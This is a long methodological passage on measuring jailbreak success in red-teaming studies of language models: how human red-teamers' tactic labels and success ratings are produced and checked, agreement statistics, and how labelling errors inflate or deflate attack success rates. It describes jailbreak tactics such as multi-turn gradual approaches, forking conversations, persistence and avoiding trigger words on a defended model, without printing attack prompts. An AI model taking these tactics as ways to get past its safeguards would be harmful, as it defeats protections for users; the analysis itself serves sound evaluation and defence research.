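The turn counts limit how often the most surprising version of the result, in which a person types one plain sentence and the model complies, can have occurred. The four success rates imply 685 successes in total. If the 91.62% that Li and colleagues report for conversations of more than one turn applies to all 685, about 57 successes came from a single message. At most, all 57 were plain requests, and fewer were if any used a disguise or a story.

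Four defences and 240 behaviours give 960 combinations, so the 57 successes are about 6% of the total. This is close to ZeroShot's average of 7.2% over the three defences it was run on. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human red-teamers did not try a single plain message on every behaviour. Still, if simple automated prompts normally succeed about this often with one message, a similar rate from people needs no special explanation. The 57 successes could also be unevenly spread, with most on DERTA and hardly any on RR.

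The percentage may cover only the 537 conversations that the team released. 492 out of 537 is 91.62%, and no whole number of conversations out of 685 gives that figure. This could be a coincidence, but one ICLR reviewer found only HarmBench material in the supplementary files, which fits this reading. If the percentage does cover only the released conversations, there are 45 known single-message successes and about 148 more successes whose length nobody has reported. The estimate of 57 then assumes that the unreleased conversations were about as long as the released ones. If all the unreleased ones were single messages, the total would be 193, or 28% of all successes, but such an extreme difference is hard to believe.

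A single-message success may also have come after failed attempts that the submission leaves out. Several red-teamers mention "forking", which seems to mean going back to an earlier point in a conversation and continuing from there. A red-teamer could send a plain request, get a refusal, go back, change a word and try again. If they submit only the last branch, it looks like a success on the first try. The paper does not explain whether discarded branches count as turns.

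The average times also support this. A successful jailbreak took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, which is much longer than it takes to type a plain request. These averages cover all seven tactics, so some direct requests may still have succeeded quickly, but quick successes were not typical of the study.

### How red-teamers chose the tactic label

Most of the successes labelled "Direct Request" may therefore have been longer conversations, and the label depends on how a red-teamer summed up the whole exchange. The paper gives no rule for deciding which of two tactics is dominant, so one red-teamer may choose the tactic in the message that worked and another the tactic used for most of the conversation.

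The categories overlap even for short exchanges. The paper's phishing-email example of a direct request also partly fits "Output Format" and arguably fits a subcategory of "Injection" that covers giving the model a set of instructions it must follow. A careful red-teamer could defend any of the three labels.

Longer conversations are harder to classify. In the paper's example of a hidden-intention conversation, the red-teamer first asks about romance scams on behalf of a relative. After a few questions about how such scammers operate, they ask for a sample script with talking points and answers to objections, in nearly the same words as the original HarmBench behaviour. The paper labels the conversation as a gradual approach, which fits it as a whole, but the message asking for the script is by itself a fairly plain request for harmful material. A red-teamer who judged by that message could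 have labelled the conversation "Direct Request" without obviously breaking the definition.

The list of tactics also has no category for persistence or for arguing with the model, although the survey mentions both: repeated requests on DERTA, "logical appeals" on CYGNET and logical reasoning on LAT. If someone asks plainly, receives a refusal, explains why the refusal makes no sense and asks again, none of the other six labels fits well, and "Direct Request" is the natural choice. The category may therefore include conversations in which the red-teamer used pressure but no trick.

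Red-teamers may also have made the opposite mistake and labeled direct requests as other tactics. Someone who added a small formatting request to an otherwise plain question may have credited the format, and someone who began with a story that the model ignored, then asked plainly, may have credited the story. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which kind of mistake was more common, but the gap in the list makes an excess of direct-request labels somewhat more likely.

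Even a modest error rate would matter if genuine direct requests were rare. In an invented example, 40 of the 685 successes are plain requests throughout, and red-teamers label 36 of them correctly. If they also label one in ten of the other 645 as direct requests, they add about 65 conversations. The chart would then show about 100 direct requests, or 15% of all successes, but only about a third of those would fit the definition. Most of the conversations in a rare category can therefore be mislabelled even when nine in ten labels are right.

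The paper describes no check of the tactic labels. The reviewers and the automatic judge decided whether a reply was harmful and answered the behaviour, not which tactic the red-teamer had used. The labels are unlikely to be arbitrary, because the team trained all red-teamers in the same way and Scale AI had developed the categories over dozens of commercial projects. But the paper reports no test in which two people label the same conversation independently, so the size of the error is unknown.

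A wrong tactic label moves a success from one category to another without changing the overall attack success rate. So the reviewer's puzzle could arise even if all 685 successes were genuine jailbreaks.

### What the released conversations can settle

Researchers can answer some of these questions with existing data. The team released 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, about five per conversation, as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). Each conversation comes with its tactic label, the time taken, the temperature and a note from the red-teamer about the approach. Li, Han and colleagues ask researchers to apply for access and restrict the data to research use.

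Anyone with access could count the conversations labelled "Direct Request" and see how many consist of one message. They could also read the notes for signs of earlier failed attempts, and have two people relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.1 also wrote a review, in which it suggested a similar check, using the conversation logs to report the number of turns for each tactic.

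However, the released conversations are not a random sample of the successes, because the team removed many behaviours on biological, chemical and cyber threats for legal and safety reasons. Developers tend to guard these areas closely, so plain requests are least likely to succeed there. The remaining conversations lean towards misinformation, harassment and other topics where plain requests have a better chance. The share of direct requests may therefore be higher in the public data than in the whole study.

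There is a hint of the same thing in the one part of the study where every question was about dangerous biology. The target was RMU, a version of the same Llama model from which training had removed hazardous knowledge. The red-teamers spent 240 hours in total on 43 questions, with no time limit per question, and Li and colleagues report a success rate of 51.2%. In the survey, nobody credited direct requests. The model tended to produce gibberish in response to certain key words, which red-teamers described having to avoid. Some asked simple questions about individual terms, but only to find out which ones caused the trouble. This exercise differed from the main one in its questions, time limits and grading, so it can't show that the subject made the difference. It does suggest that direct requests are of little use when a defence reacts to the vocabulary of the request, as RR also did.

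The public data include the red-teamers' messages but not the model's replies, which the team removed as a safety measure. Outside readers can therefore judge whether a request was plain, but for whether the answer was harmful or complete, they have to rely on the people who labelled the replies at the time.

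## How people label jailbreak success and check the labels

The success labels in the Scale AI study came from several people working in sequence, followed by a language model. Several steps in this process remove false positives (failed attempts labelled as successes), but hardly any recover false negatives (successes labelled as failures). Even so, many studies don't use human labels at all. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found human annotation in only 13 and no definition of harm in 23.

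### The Scale AI pipeline

The red-teamer who made the attempt is the first to rate it, as a failure, a partial success or a full success. After a partial success, a second red-teamer tries the same behaviour without seeing what the first one did. Li and colleagues mention a second attempt only after a partial success, so it seems that nobody retries a behaviour after an outright failure.

If either red-teamer rates an attempt fully successful, a reviewer checks it against the instructions written for HarmBench's automatic classifier. If the reviewer rejects the claim, a third red-teamer starts over, again with no information from the earlier attempts. A second reviewer checks the new attempt if the third red-teamer rates it fully successful. If the second reviewer also rejects the claim, the team discards the attempt and gives up on the behaviour.

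GPT-4o then judges the conversations that people approved, using the same HarmBench criteria. The team drops any in which GPT-4o flags no reply as harmful. Between 88.4% and 94.3% of the approved conversations passed this check, depending on the defence.

Li and colleagues write in an appendix that two human reviewers must approve a jailbreak. Their step-by-step account has only one reviewer for each attempt, so the other approval is presumably the red-teamer's own rating. That rating is weaker evidence than a second outside opinion, because the red-teamer has just spent up to half an hour trying to make the attempt work. The reviewer isn't wholly independent either, because only attempts the red-teamer rated as full successes are reviewed, so the reviewer already knows that a colleague thinks the attempt worked.

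Nobody reviews the attempts that red-teamers rated as failed or partial. If a red-teamer gets a complete answer but rates it as partial because they expected more detail, that conversation is left out, and the behaviour counts as broken only if the second red-teamer succeeds. If the red-teamer rates a real success as failed, there seems to be no second try. A mistaken rejection by the second reviewer or by GPT-4o is also final. A mistaken rejection by the first reviewer leads to a new attempt, so the behaviour may still count as broken, but the original conversation is left out.

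Red-teamers may rarely miss their own successes, since they have good reason to look for them. Li and colleagues checked for missed successes in the automated attacks. GPT-4o screened the replies, then people reviewed all 464 that it had flagged and a random 100 that it had not. They found no missed successes in the 100. The team does not describe a similar check of failed human attempts.

### Other ways to label and check

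A common alternative is to have several people label every response and to accept the majority verdict. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, did this with three graduate students in computer science, and treated the result as the truth when they compared automatic judges. Voting removes a good deal of random error. If each labeller is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

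0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the labellers share. If three computer scientists can't tell a working chemical recipe from an invented one, they will probably all make the same mistake, and the error won't show in their unanimous vote.

JailbreakQR, a data set for testing automatic judges, also relies on three votes. Mu (2026) reports in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that the data set's makers put 260 harmful questions to four models under five kinds of attack and sampled 400 of the resulting question-and-answer pairs. Three annotators labelled each pair as failed, partially successful or successful, and the majority decided. Mu doesn't explain what happened if all three chose different labels. Computing a single success rate also requires a decision about partial successes. Mu counts them as successes when reducing the labels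 to success or failure, while Li and colleagues leave them out of their rate.

Bringing in a third labeller only when two disagree saves work. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, had two people independently label each of 800 attempted jailbreaks, and a third settled the disputes. The labellers judged whether the model had strayed from its assigned task and, separately, whether the attacker had got what they wanted. OPT, an older open model, strayed from its task in 58% of cases, and the attacker got what they wanted in 11%. Labellers asked for a single verdict could easily have produced either figure.

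Labellers should also not know what an automatic judge or another person has concluded. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), four of the researchers labelled 100 responses in a single session without knowing the success rate the automatic judges had produced. Wan and colleagues used one labeller, the paper's first author. He or she practised on 520 responses, wrote down a criterion, and kept it unchanged while labelling another 1,040. The labelling screen showed the request, the reply and the criterion, but no judge's verdict.

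Fixing the criterion in advance prevents the labeller from adjusting it to suit the results. But with a single labeller, nobody can tell how many of the 48 successes another careful reader would have rejected. Wan and colleagues therefore present the labels as one reference point, without claiming they are the truth.

The annotators in *SALSA* (2026) did not see one another's ratings, but they rated only responses that the team had already identified as successful attacks. Like Scale AI's reviewers, they could find responses wrongly counted as successes but not successes that had been missed.

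To collect hard cases for their data set, JailMeter-Eva, Huang and colleagues put 60 malicious questions through 11 jailbreak methods and sent the 660 resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini. They threw out replies that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also have removed any reply that apologised and then complied. They labelled 330 of the remaining replies, using their strict rule that only a complete answer counts as a success. Mu counts 73 successes among them but gives neither the number of annotators nor an agreement figure for this data set, so it is unclear how consistently people applied the rule.

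Labellers can also settle disagreements by discussion. Wan and colleagues did this for their literature review, though not for the success labels. Two authors each classified half of the papers, then checked all the classifications together. Discussion is good for catching obvious mistakes, such as an overlooked paragraph, but the more forceful person may win the argument. It can also hide how much the labellers disagreed. Only one author classified each paper before the discussion, so Wan and colleagues can't report how often the two would have agreed independently.

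Some replies need an expert to judge them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early Anthropic study, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) suggested asking outside organisations to red-team the models in their own fields, and letting crowdworkers flag conversations that only an expert could judge. Experts can check whether instructions are correct, but they may still disagree about how harmful those instructions are. The outside reviewers employed by Timm and colleagues disagreed in this way about some chemistry and explosives requests.

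A competition can also let entrants appeal when a judge rejects their jailbreak. Appeals help recover false negatives, because entrants know their conversations well and have a strong motive to contest mistaken rejections. But entrants have no incentive to appeal a wrongly awarded success, so appeals can only raise the measured success rate unless someone also checks the accepted entries.

### Why labellers disagree

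Ganguli and colleagues asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot behave badly and to rate their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. For 1,000 of the conversations, three other people then rated the attack on the same scale. Agreement was low but improved somewhat when the researchers left out the attackers' own ratings. Attackers may judge differently because they know what they were trying to get. These reviewers also shared a chat channel for asking questions and swapping examples, which may have brought their standards closer together.

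Partial answers often cause disagreement. Rao and colleagues' annotators disagreed about cases in which a model did part of its assigned task before doing what the attacker wanted. Some annotators were also more lenient than others about what counts as following a task or satisfying an attacker. Adding a middle label can accommodate partial answers, but people then have to agree on which answers count as partial.

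Wrong answers can look as harmful as correct ones. Some mistakes are obvious. In one reply that Wan and colleagues received, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. Others are nearly impossible to detect by reading. Ganguli and colleagues tested models that produced what looked like people's private details. Some of the addresses appeared to be invented, but the researchers found it difficult to verify details such as social security numbers.

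Labellers may not know enough to tell whether an answer is correct. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept a fabricated claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers could evaluate instructions for bombs or methamphetamine. In the Scale AI study, 94 of the 240 behaviours concern cybercrime or chemical and biological threats, and only a minority of the red-teamers had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

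This lack of expertise matters less under HarmBench's criteria, because the reviewer only has to decide whether the model clearly tried to comply. Wan and colleagues chose a similar rule for the most serious requests. A reply about weapons or hacking counts as a success if it offers steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. People don't need to be chemists to apply that rule, and they will probably agree more often. However, the resulting success rate includes answers that would be useless to a criminal.

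For milder requests, such as fake news, Wan and colleagues require content that could plausibly cause harm, so the label depends more on the labeller's own views. One model responded to a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two automatic judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. People could easily disagree in the same way.

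This kind of disagreement may not show up among people with similar backgrounds. The Scale AI red-teamers were all American or Canadian, and the largest category of behaviours was misinformation, where opinions about harm vary most. If the reviewers came from the same pool, they may have agreed with the red-teamers more often than a broader group would have, without being more accurate.

Fatigue probably adds errors too, though it is harder to document. The annotator for Wan and colleagues read 1,560 responses, including the practice round, and more than nine in ten of the final batch were failures. After reading fifty failures in a row, an annotator may be tempted to skim the next response. The annotator could mark a response as unsure and return to it, which helps with difficult cases but not with responses misread in haste. Researchers could measure this problem by repeating some early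 items near the end and counting how many labels change.

Payment can also influence the labels. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and the rest by the hour. Nobody earned more by claiming a success, but those paid by the set could earn more by working quickly. Some reused a template that asked for insults, changing only the target and the first letter. Paying red-teamers for each success instead would reward generous self-ratings and make independent review much more important.

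Li and colleagues don't mention pay in their description of the pipeline. Even without a bonus, a red-teamer who has spent half an hour failing to jailbreak a model has some reason to judge an ambiguous reply a success.

### How rare successes affect agreement statistics

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. When successes are rare, this share is high almost automatically, because two people who reject nearly everything will seldom differ. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected from two people who label at random, each at their own usual rate, then

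κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two people label 100 responses. Both call the same response a success, and both call 94 others failures. The first labeller also sees 3 successes that the second rejects, and the second sees 2 that the first rejects. They agree on 95% of the responses. The first has found 4 successes in total and the second 3, so the agreement expected by chance is

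0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324,

and kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. Nearly all of the impressive 95% comes from easy rejections. At least one of the two saw a success in six responses, and they agreed on only one of those.

If they had instead agreed on 47 successes and 48 failures, with the same five disputes, raw agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be 0.90.

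Raw agreement can also be high while kappa is low when researchers compare an automatic judge with a person. In Wan and colleagues' counts, OpenAI's moderation tool matched their annotator on 960 of 1,040 responses, or 92%. Kappa was only 0.21, because the tool missed 35 of the annotator's 48 successes and flagged 45 responses that the annotator had labeled failures. A judge that called every response a failure would have had higher raw agreement, at 95%, and a kappa of 0.

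But kappa can be low even when labellers are careful, because it also depends on how common successes are. If two labellers each recognise 90% of true successes and 95% of true failures, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa should be about 0.72 when half the responses are true successes and about 0.23 when only 2% are.

Kappa is also unstable when there are few successes. In the example with 100 responses, if the second labeller had also marked just one of the three successes that only the first marked, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.48. A published kappa therefore means little unless the number of successes is reported with it.

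*SALSA* uses Gwet's AC2 instead of kappa. Its annotators rated only claimed successes, so their ratings clustered at the top of the scale, which lowers kappa just as rare successes do. AC2 estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the labellers call successes. In the same example, q is 0.035, so chance agreement is only about 0.07 and AC2 is 0.95.

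The same 100 pairs of labels give 0.26 or 0.95, depending on the statistic. Readers can't tell from either number that the two people agreed on one of the six cases that at least one of them labeled a success. It is best to publish all four counts: both yes, both no, and each kind of split.

### What the published figures mean

| Study | Who labelled each item | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
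| Ganguli and colleagues | The attacker and three reviewers | Fleiss's kappa 0.32 on the five-point scale, 0.49 with two labels |
| Ganguli and colleagues, reviewers only | Three reviewers | Fleiss's kappa 0.55 with two labels |
| Rao and colleagues | Two people, with a third for disputes | Kappa 0.6 |
| *Rainbow Teaming* | Four researchers | 0.83, apparently raw agreement |
| JailbreakQR, as described by Mu | Three annotators | Krippendorff's alpha 0.823 |

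Fleiss's kappa extends the same idea to more than two labellers. Ganguli and colleagues used it and described the agreement as poor to fair. Part of the problem was the five-point scale, because a 3 and a 4 count as a disagreement unless the researchers group both as success. The labellers also had no definition of success, so each person probably applied their own. Low agreement can also occur when successes are rare, but that is an unlikely explanation here because attackers in the whole data set reported success about 35% of the time.

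The figure of 0.6 from Rao and colleagues is harder to interpret without the raw counts. With two labels, it would mean that labellers agreed on 80% of items if half the items were successes, and on about 90% if 15% were. The study's success rates were 11% to 20%, which is closer to the second case. Many of the attempts tried to divert a model from a harmless task such as translation, so the figure may not apply to judgements about dangerous content.

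The agreement in *Rainbow Teaming* may be about the same, although the raw figure of 83% looks much higher. The four labellers called 70% of the responses successes on average. Two people who each labelled 70% of responses as successes at random would agree 58% of the time, so raw agreement of 83% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between annotators with the amount expected by chance. The JailbreakQR annotators had an alpha of 0.823, which means they disagreed about 18% as much as they would have by chance. This is good agreement, but the version of alpha used here helps to raise the figure because it gives less weight to a disagreement between neighbouring labels than to one between "failed" and "successful". The annotators could therefore have disagreed fairly often over whether an answer was partial or complete without lowering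 alpha much.

JailbreakQR also includes plain refusals, which are easy to label. The eight automatic judges that Wan and colleagues compared were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator found. Agreement over a whole data set can therefore be high even when people have trouble labelling the responses that determine the success rate. Agreement on JailMeter-Eva, which leaves out most refusals, would probably be lower for equally skilled labellers.

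Agreement also isn't the same as accuracy, because annotators can all make the same mistake. Mu therefore says that automatic judges agree with human labels, and avoids calling them correct.

Two judges can also agree with people about equally often and still give different success rates. In *Rainbow Teaming*, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 81% of the time and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, 78% of the time. People agreed with each other 83% of the time, so the paper concludes that both are good substitutes for human labellers. But on the same 100 responses, the success rate was 66% according to GPT-4, 70% according to people and 77% according to Llama Guard. Agreement rates don't show whether a judge counts more or fewer successes than people do.

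To measure the labels' accuracy, researchers need to compare them with something more reliable. They can test code on an isolated computer or have a chemist check a list of steps. No such test exists for a slanted article about a war, so the best available standard may be a written criterion that different people apply consistently.

In the Scale AI study, Li and colleagues report how often GPT-4o accepted what the human reviewers had approved, but not how often the reviewers rejected a red-teamer's claim or whether two reviewers would have agreed. The team could calculate the first reviewers' rejection rate by counting the third attempts, because every rejection by a first reviewer sent the behaviour to a third red-teamer.

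## How labelling errors raise or lower a measured success rate

Labelling errors can raise or lower a measured attack success rate, depending on how often the attack really works. Even a careful labeller tends to report too many successes when true successes are rare and too few when they are common.

### The measured rate and the crossover point

Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts and 20 truly succeed. A labeller with a sensitivity of 0.85 recognises 17 of the 20. If the labeller's specificity is 0.95, they also mislabel 5% of the 980 failures, or 49, as successes. The labeller reports 66 successes, or 6.6%, when the true rate is 2%, and only about a quarter of the reported successes are real.

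For a true rate p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the measured rate q is on average

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Se × p is the share of attempts that succeed and get the right label, and (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) is the share that fail and get the wrong one. The same labeller gives these results at other true rates:

| True rate | True successes caught, per 1,000 attempts | False positives, per 1,000 attempts | Measured rate |
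|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 49 | 6.6% |
| 25% | 212.5 | 37.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 425 | 25 | 45% |
| 90% | 765 | 5 | 77% |

The measured rate is right when false positives and false negatives are equally numerous, so that (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Se)p. Solving for p gives the crossover point:

p = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)).

For this labeller, the crossover point is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Errors raise the measured success rate when the true rate is below 25% and lower it when the true rate is above 25%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the bias grows in proportion to the distance from it. Their example is a more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates any true success rate below 75%.

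A measured success rate can be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong, because false positives and false negatives offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue, reports a judge with 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall rate moved by only 4 percentage points. Such a judge is accurate enough for estimating a rate, but not for choosing individual conversations to study or release.

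Labelling errors inflate measured success rates most for tactics that rarely work, and plain requests are often among them. With a specificity of 0.95, a tactic that never works still appears to succeed 5% of the time. Errors also shrink the measured differences between tactics. A tactic that works 50% of the time is 25 times as successful as one that works 2% of the time, but with measured rates of 45% and 6.6%, it appears less than seven times as successful.

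Measured success rates may be less inflated for plain requests than this suggests. When a plain request fails, the model often gives a flat refusal, which is easy to label, so specificity may be higher than for tactics that produce stories or garbled text. If specificity were 0.995 instead of 0.95, a true success rate of 2% would be measured as only 2.2%. Timm and colleagues recorded no successes for 180 plain requests, which also shows that a labelling process can have very few false positives. If theirs had wrongly labelled 5% of the requests as successes, they would have recorded about nine.

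### Repeated attempts

When one success is enough to count a behaviour as broken, so is one false positive. If the labeller wrongly accepts 2% of failures, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 30 failed tries is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%.

A specificity of 98% per reply becomes about 55% per behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example. With 50 tries at each behaviour, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate labels 39.5% of behaviours as successes even when every try fails.

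Repetition also makes false negatives less important. If a model gives two harmful replies to the same request, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 misses both only about 2% of the time, again assuming independent errors. As the number of tries grows, labelling errors increasingly tend to raise the measured success rate rather than lower it.

The accuracy needed to prevent this is hard to reach and hard to verify. To keep the chance of a false success over 30 tries below 5%, a judge can wrongly accept at most about 0.17% of failures. By the rule of three used earlier, someone would have to check about 1,750 true failures and find no false positives to be reasonably confident that the judge meets this limit.

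The problem is worst for attacks that rely on many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, includes an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the spelling of a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. Over 10,000 failed attempts, a judge that wrongly accepts one failure in 10,000 would report at least one false success about 63% of the time. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers adjusted for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

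The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If a quarter of flagged replies are real successes, one flagged reply gives a 25% chance that the behaviour is truly broken, and five independent ones give

1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%.

Five flagged replies are much less convincing if they all contain the same harmless passage that confuses the judge.

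### Checking only the claimed successes

A second reviewer can remove many false positives. Suppose two labellers each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and make errors independently. The second sees only the attempts that the first called successes, and an attempt counts only if both accept it. They accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of true successes, so sensitivity falls to 0.81. They also accept 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of failures, so specificity rises to 0.99.

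Reviewing only the claimed successes moves the crossover point from 50% to 5%. The measured success rate is then barely inflated when successes are rare, but it is deflated more when they are common. Reviewing only the claimed failures has the opposite effect, with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81.

| True rate | One labeller | Second labeller reviews claimed successes | Second labeller reviews claimed failures |
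|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 59% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 91% |

The Scale AI process mostly reviews claimed successes, so its reviews tend to lower the measured success rate. However, its second and third attempts at a behaviour create more chances for false positives.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) applies the same idea to a single automatic judge. A language model judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, so the paper's method runs the judge several times and counts a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This filters out replies that the judge flags only occasionally. But if each call independently has a 90% chance of recognising a true success, requiring five unanimous verdicts catches only 59% of true successes. The paper's claim that any reply passing every call is genuinely harmful also goes too far, because a judge can make the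 same mistake on every call.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only the replies that an automatic judge had flagged, because most of the others were obvious failures and labelling them would have used up the budget. This is a reasonable way to study false positives. The paper then multiplied measured success rates by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back missed successes, so it gives Se × p, not p. For the labeller in the first example, it turns a measured 6.6% into 1.7%, close to the true 2%. At a true rate of 90%, it turns a measured 77% into only 76.5%.

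Rechecking a small sample of rejected attempts helps, but may not be enough to rule out many missed successes. If people recheck 100 and find no missed successes, up to about 3% of all rejected attempts could still be successes. For 1,000 rejected attempts, that would be 30, more than the 20 true successes in the first example.

### When the same mistakes recur

The calculations for repeated attempts and for second reviewers both assume that labelling errors are independent. In practice, a mistake often has a cause that can produce it again, such as an ambiguous behaviour or a misleading style of reply.

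Repeated attempts usually inflate the measured success rate less when the judge's false positives are concentrated on some behaviours. If the false-positive rate is 2% for every behaviour, 45% of behaviours will have at least one false success over 30 tries. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time on a tenth of the behaviours and never wrong on the rest, the average rate is still 2%, but the figure is about 10%. If it always misjudges the same 2% of behaviours, the figure is 2%, however many tries there are. Researchers would need human labels for several replies to each behaviour to find out which case applies.

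A second reviewer is less effective at catching the first labeller's mistakes if they tend to make the same ones. Suppose the reviewer accepts half of the first labeller's false positives instead of a tenth, perhaps because both misread the same replies or because the reviewer knows that a colleague has approved them. The combined specificity is then 0.95 instead of 0.99. If the reviewer also accepts slightly more of the true successes, raising the combined sensitivity from 0.81 to 0.85, a true rate of 2% again appears as 6.6%. A reviewer who always agrees with the first labeller leaves the measured rate unchanged.

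*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers some evidence that automatic judges tend to misjudge the same replies. The researchers compared four judges with human labels and found that when three judges got a reply wrong, the fourth usually did too. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but only 17% on replies that the other three had misjudged. For several behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

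A shared leaning toward one label can also produce this pattern, so it isn't a clean test of whether the judges' errors are independent. If all four judges call most replies harmful, the replies that three of them misjudge will mostly be harmless ones. The fourth will probably misjudge those too, even if its errors on harmless replies are unrelated to the others'. A better test would examine truly harmful and truly harmless replies separately. Either way, a majority vote among these judges would give little protection against their errors.

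### Correcting the measured rate

If the error rates are known, the formula can be run backwards. Solving it for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the measured rate of 6.6%, this is (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

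The denominator, called Youden's index, measures how well the labeller separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that is equally likely to label a success or a failure as a success. At 0, the labels contain no information about the true rate, so the correction is impossible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists a better-than-chance judge as a condition for using the formula.

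In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that people and the judge have both labelled. Lee and colleagues include this extra uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Suppose the judge labels n = 1,000 attempts, and the calibration set contains m₀ = 100 true failures and m₁ = 100 true successes. The raw rate of 6.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, while the corrected rate of 2% has a margin of about 5.6 points. The corrected 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 7.6%, which includes the raw rate.

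Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If the estimate were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 4.4%, and at 0.93 it would be slightly below zero. Judging more attempts automatically would hardly help, but including 1,000 true failures in the calibration set would cut the margin to about 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining human labels. When successes are rare, most of the labels should go to failures.

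It is sometimes better to leave the raw rate uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites work in epidemiology showing that correction can increase the average error. This happens with the same invented labeller at a true rate of 20%, close to the crossover point, where the raw rate is only one point too high. Including random variation, the raw rate's typical error is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the corrected rate.

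When successes are rare, it may be better still to leave out the judge. If the true rate is 2%, having people label 200 randomly chosen attempts gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Using 200 human labels to calibrate the judge instead, 100 for true successes and 100 for true failures, gives a standard error of about 2.8 points, even with 1,000 additional judge labels. The calibration set is also harder to build, because finding 100 true successes at that rate would take about 5,000 randomly chosen attempts.

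A corrected rate below zero is a common warning sign. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity rested on only three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Its classifier, which found pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, had an estimated specificity of 91/94, or 0.968. Any measured rate below 3.2% is lower than false positives alone would be expected to produce, so the corrected rate becomes zero. This does not mean that there were no true cases. The paper also computes a range by redrawing the reviewed papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times, and this range is more informative than the single figure.

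The correction also can't recover successes when the judge finds none, because with q = 0 the formula gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on errors by AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the automatic check reported no defects but people confirmed 23.

### Error rates from a different population

According to Lee and colleagues, a correction for a judge's errors stays valid when the calibration set differs from the test set. Their result requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the answer is truly a success, a condition that Fiedler spells out. Error rates measured once therefore can't be assumed to apply to every model and tactic. The calibration set may contain many more successes than the test set, but not failures that are much easier to label.

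Suppose a judge has a specificity of 0.99 on flat refusals and 0.80 on vague, rambling replies. In the calibration set, 90% of failures are refusals and the rest are vague replies, so overall specificity is 0.971. A new tactic truly succeeds 2% of the time, but half of its failures are vague, so the judge's specificity on it is only 0.895. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the measured rate is 12.0%. Correcting it with the error rates from the calibration set lowers it only to 11.1%, still more than five times the true rate.

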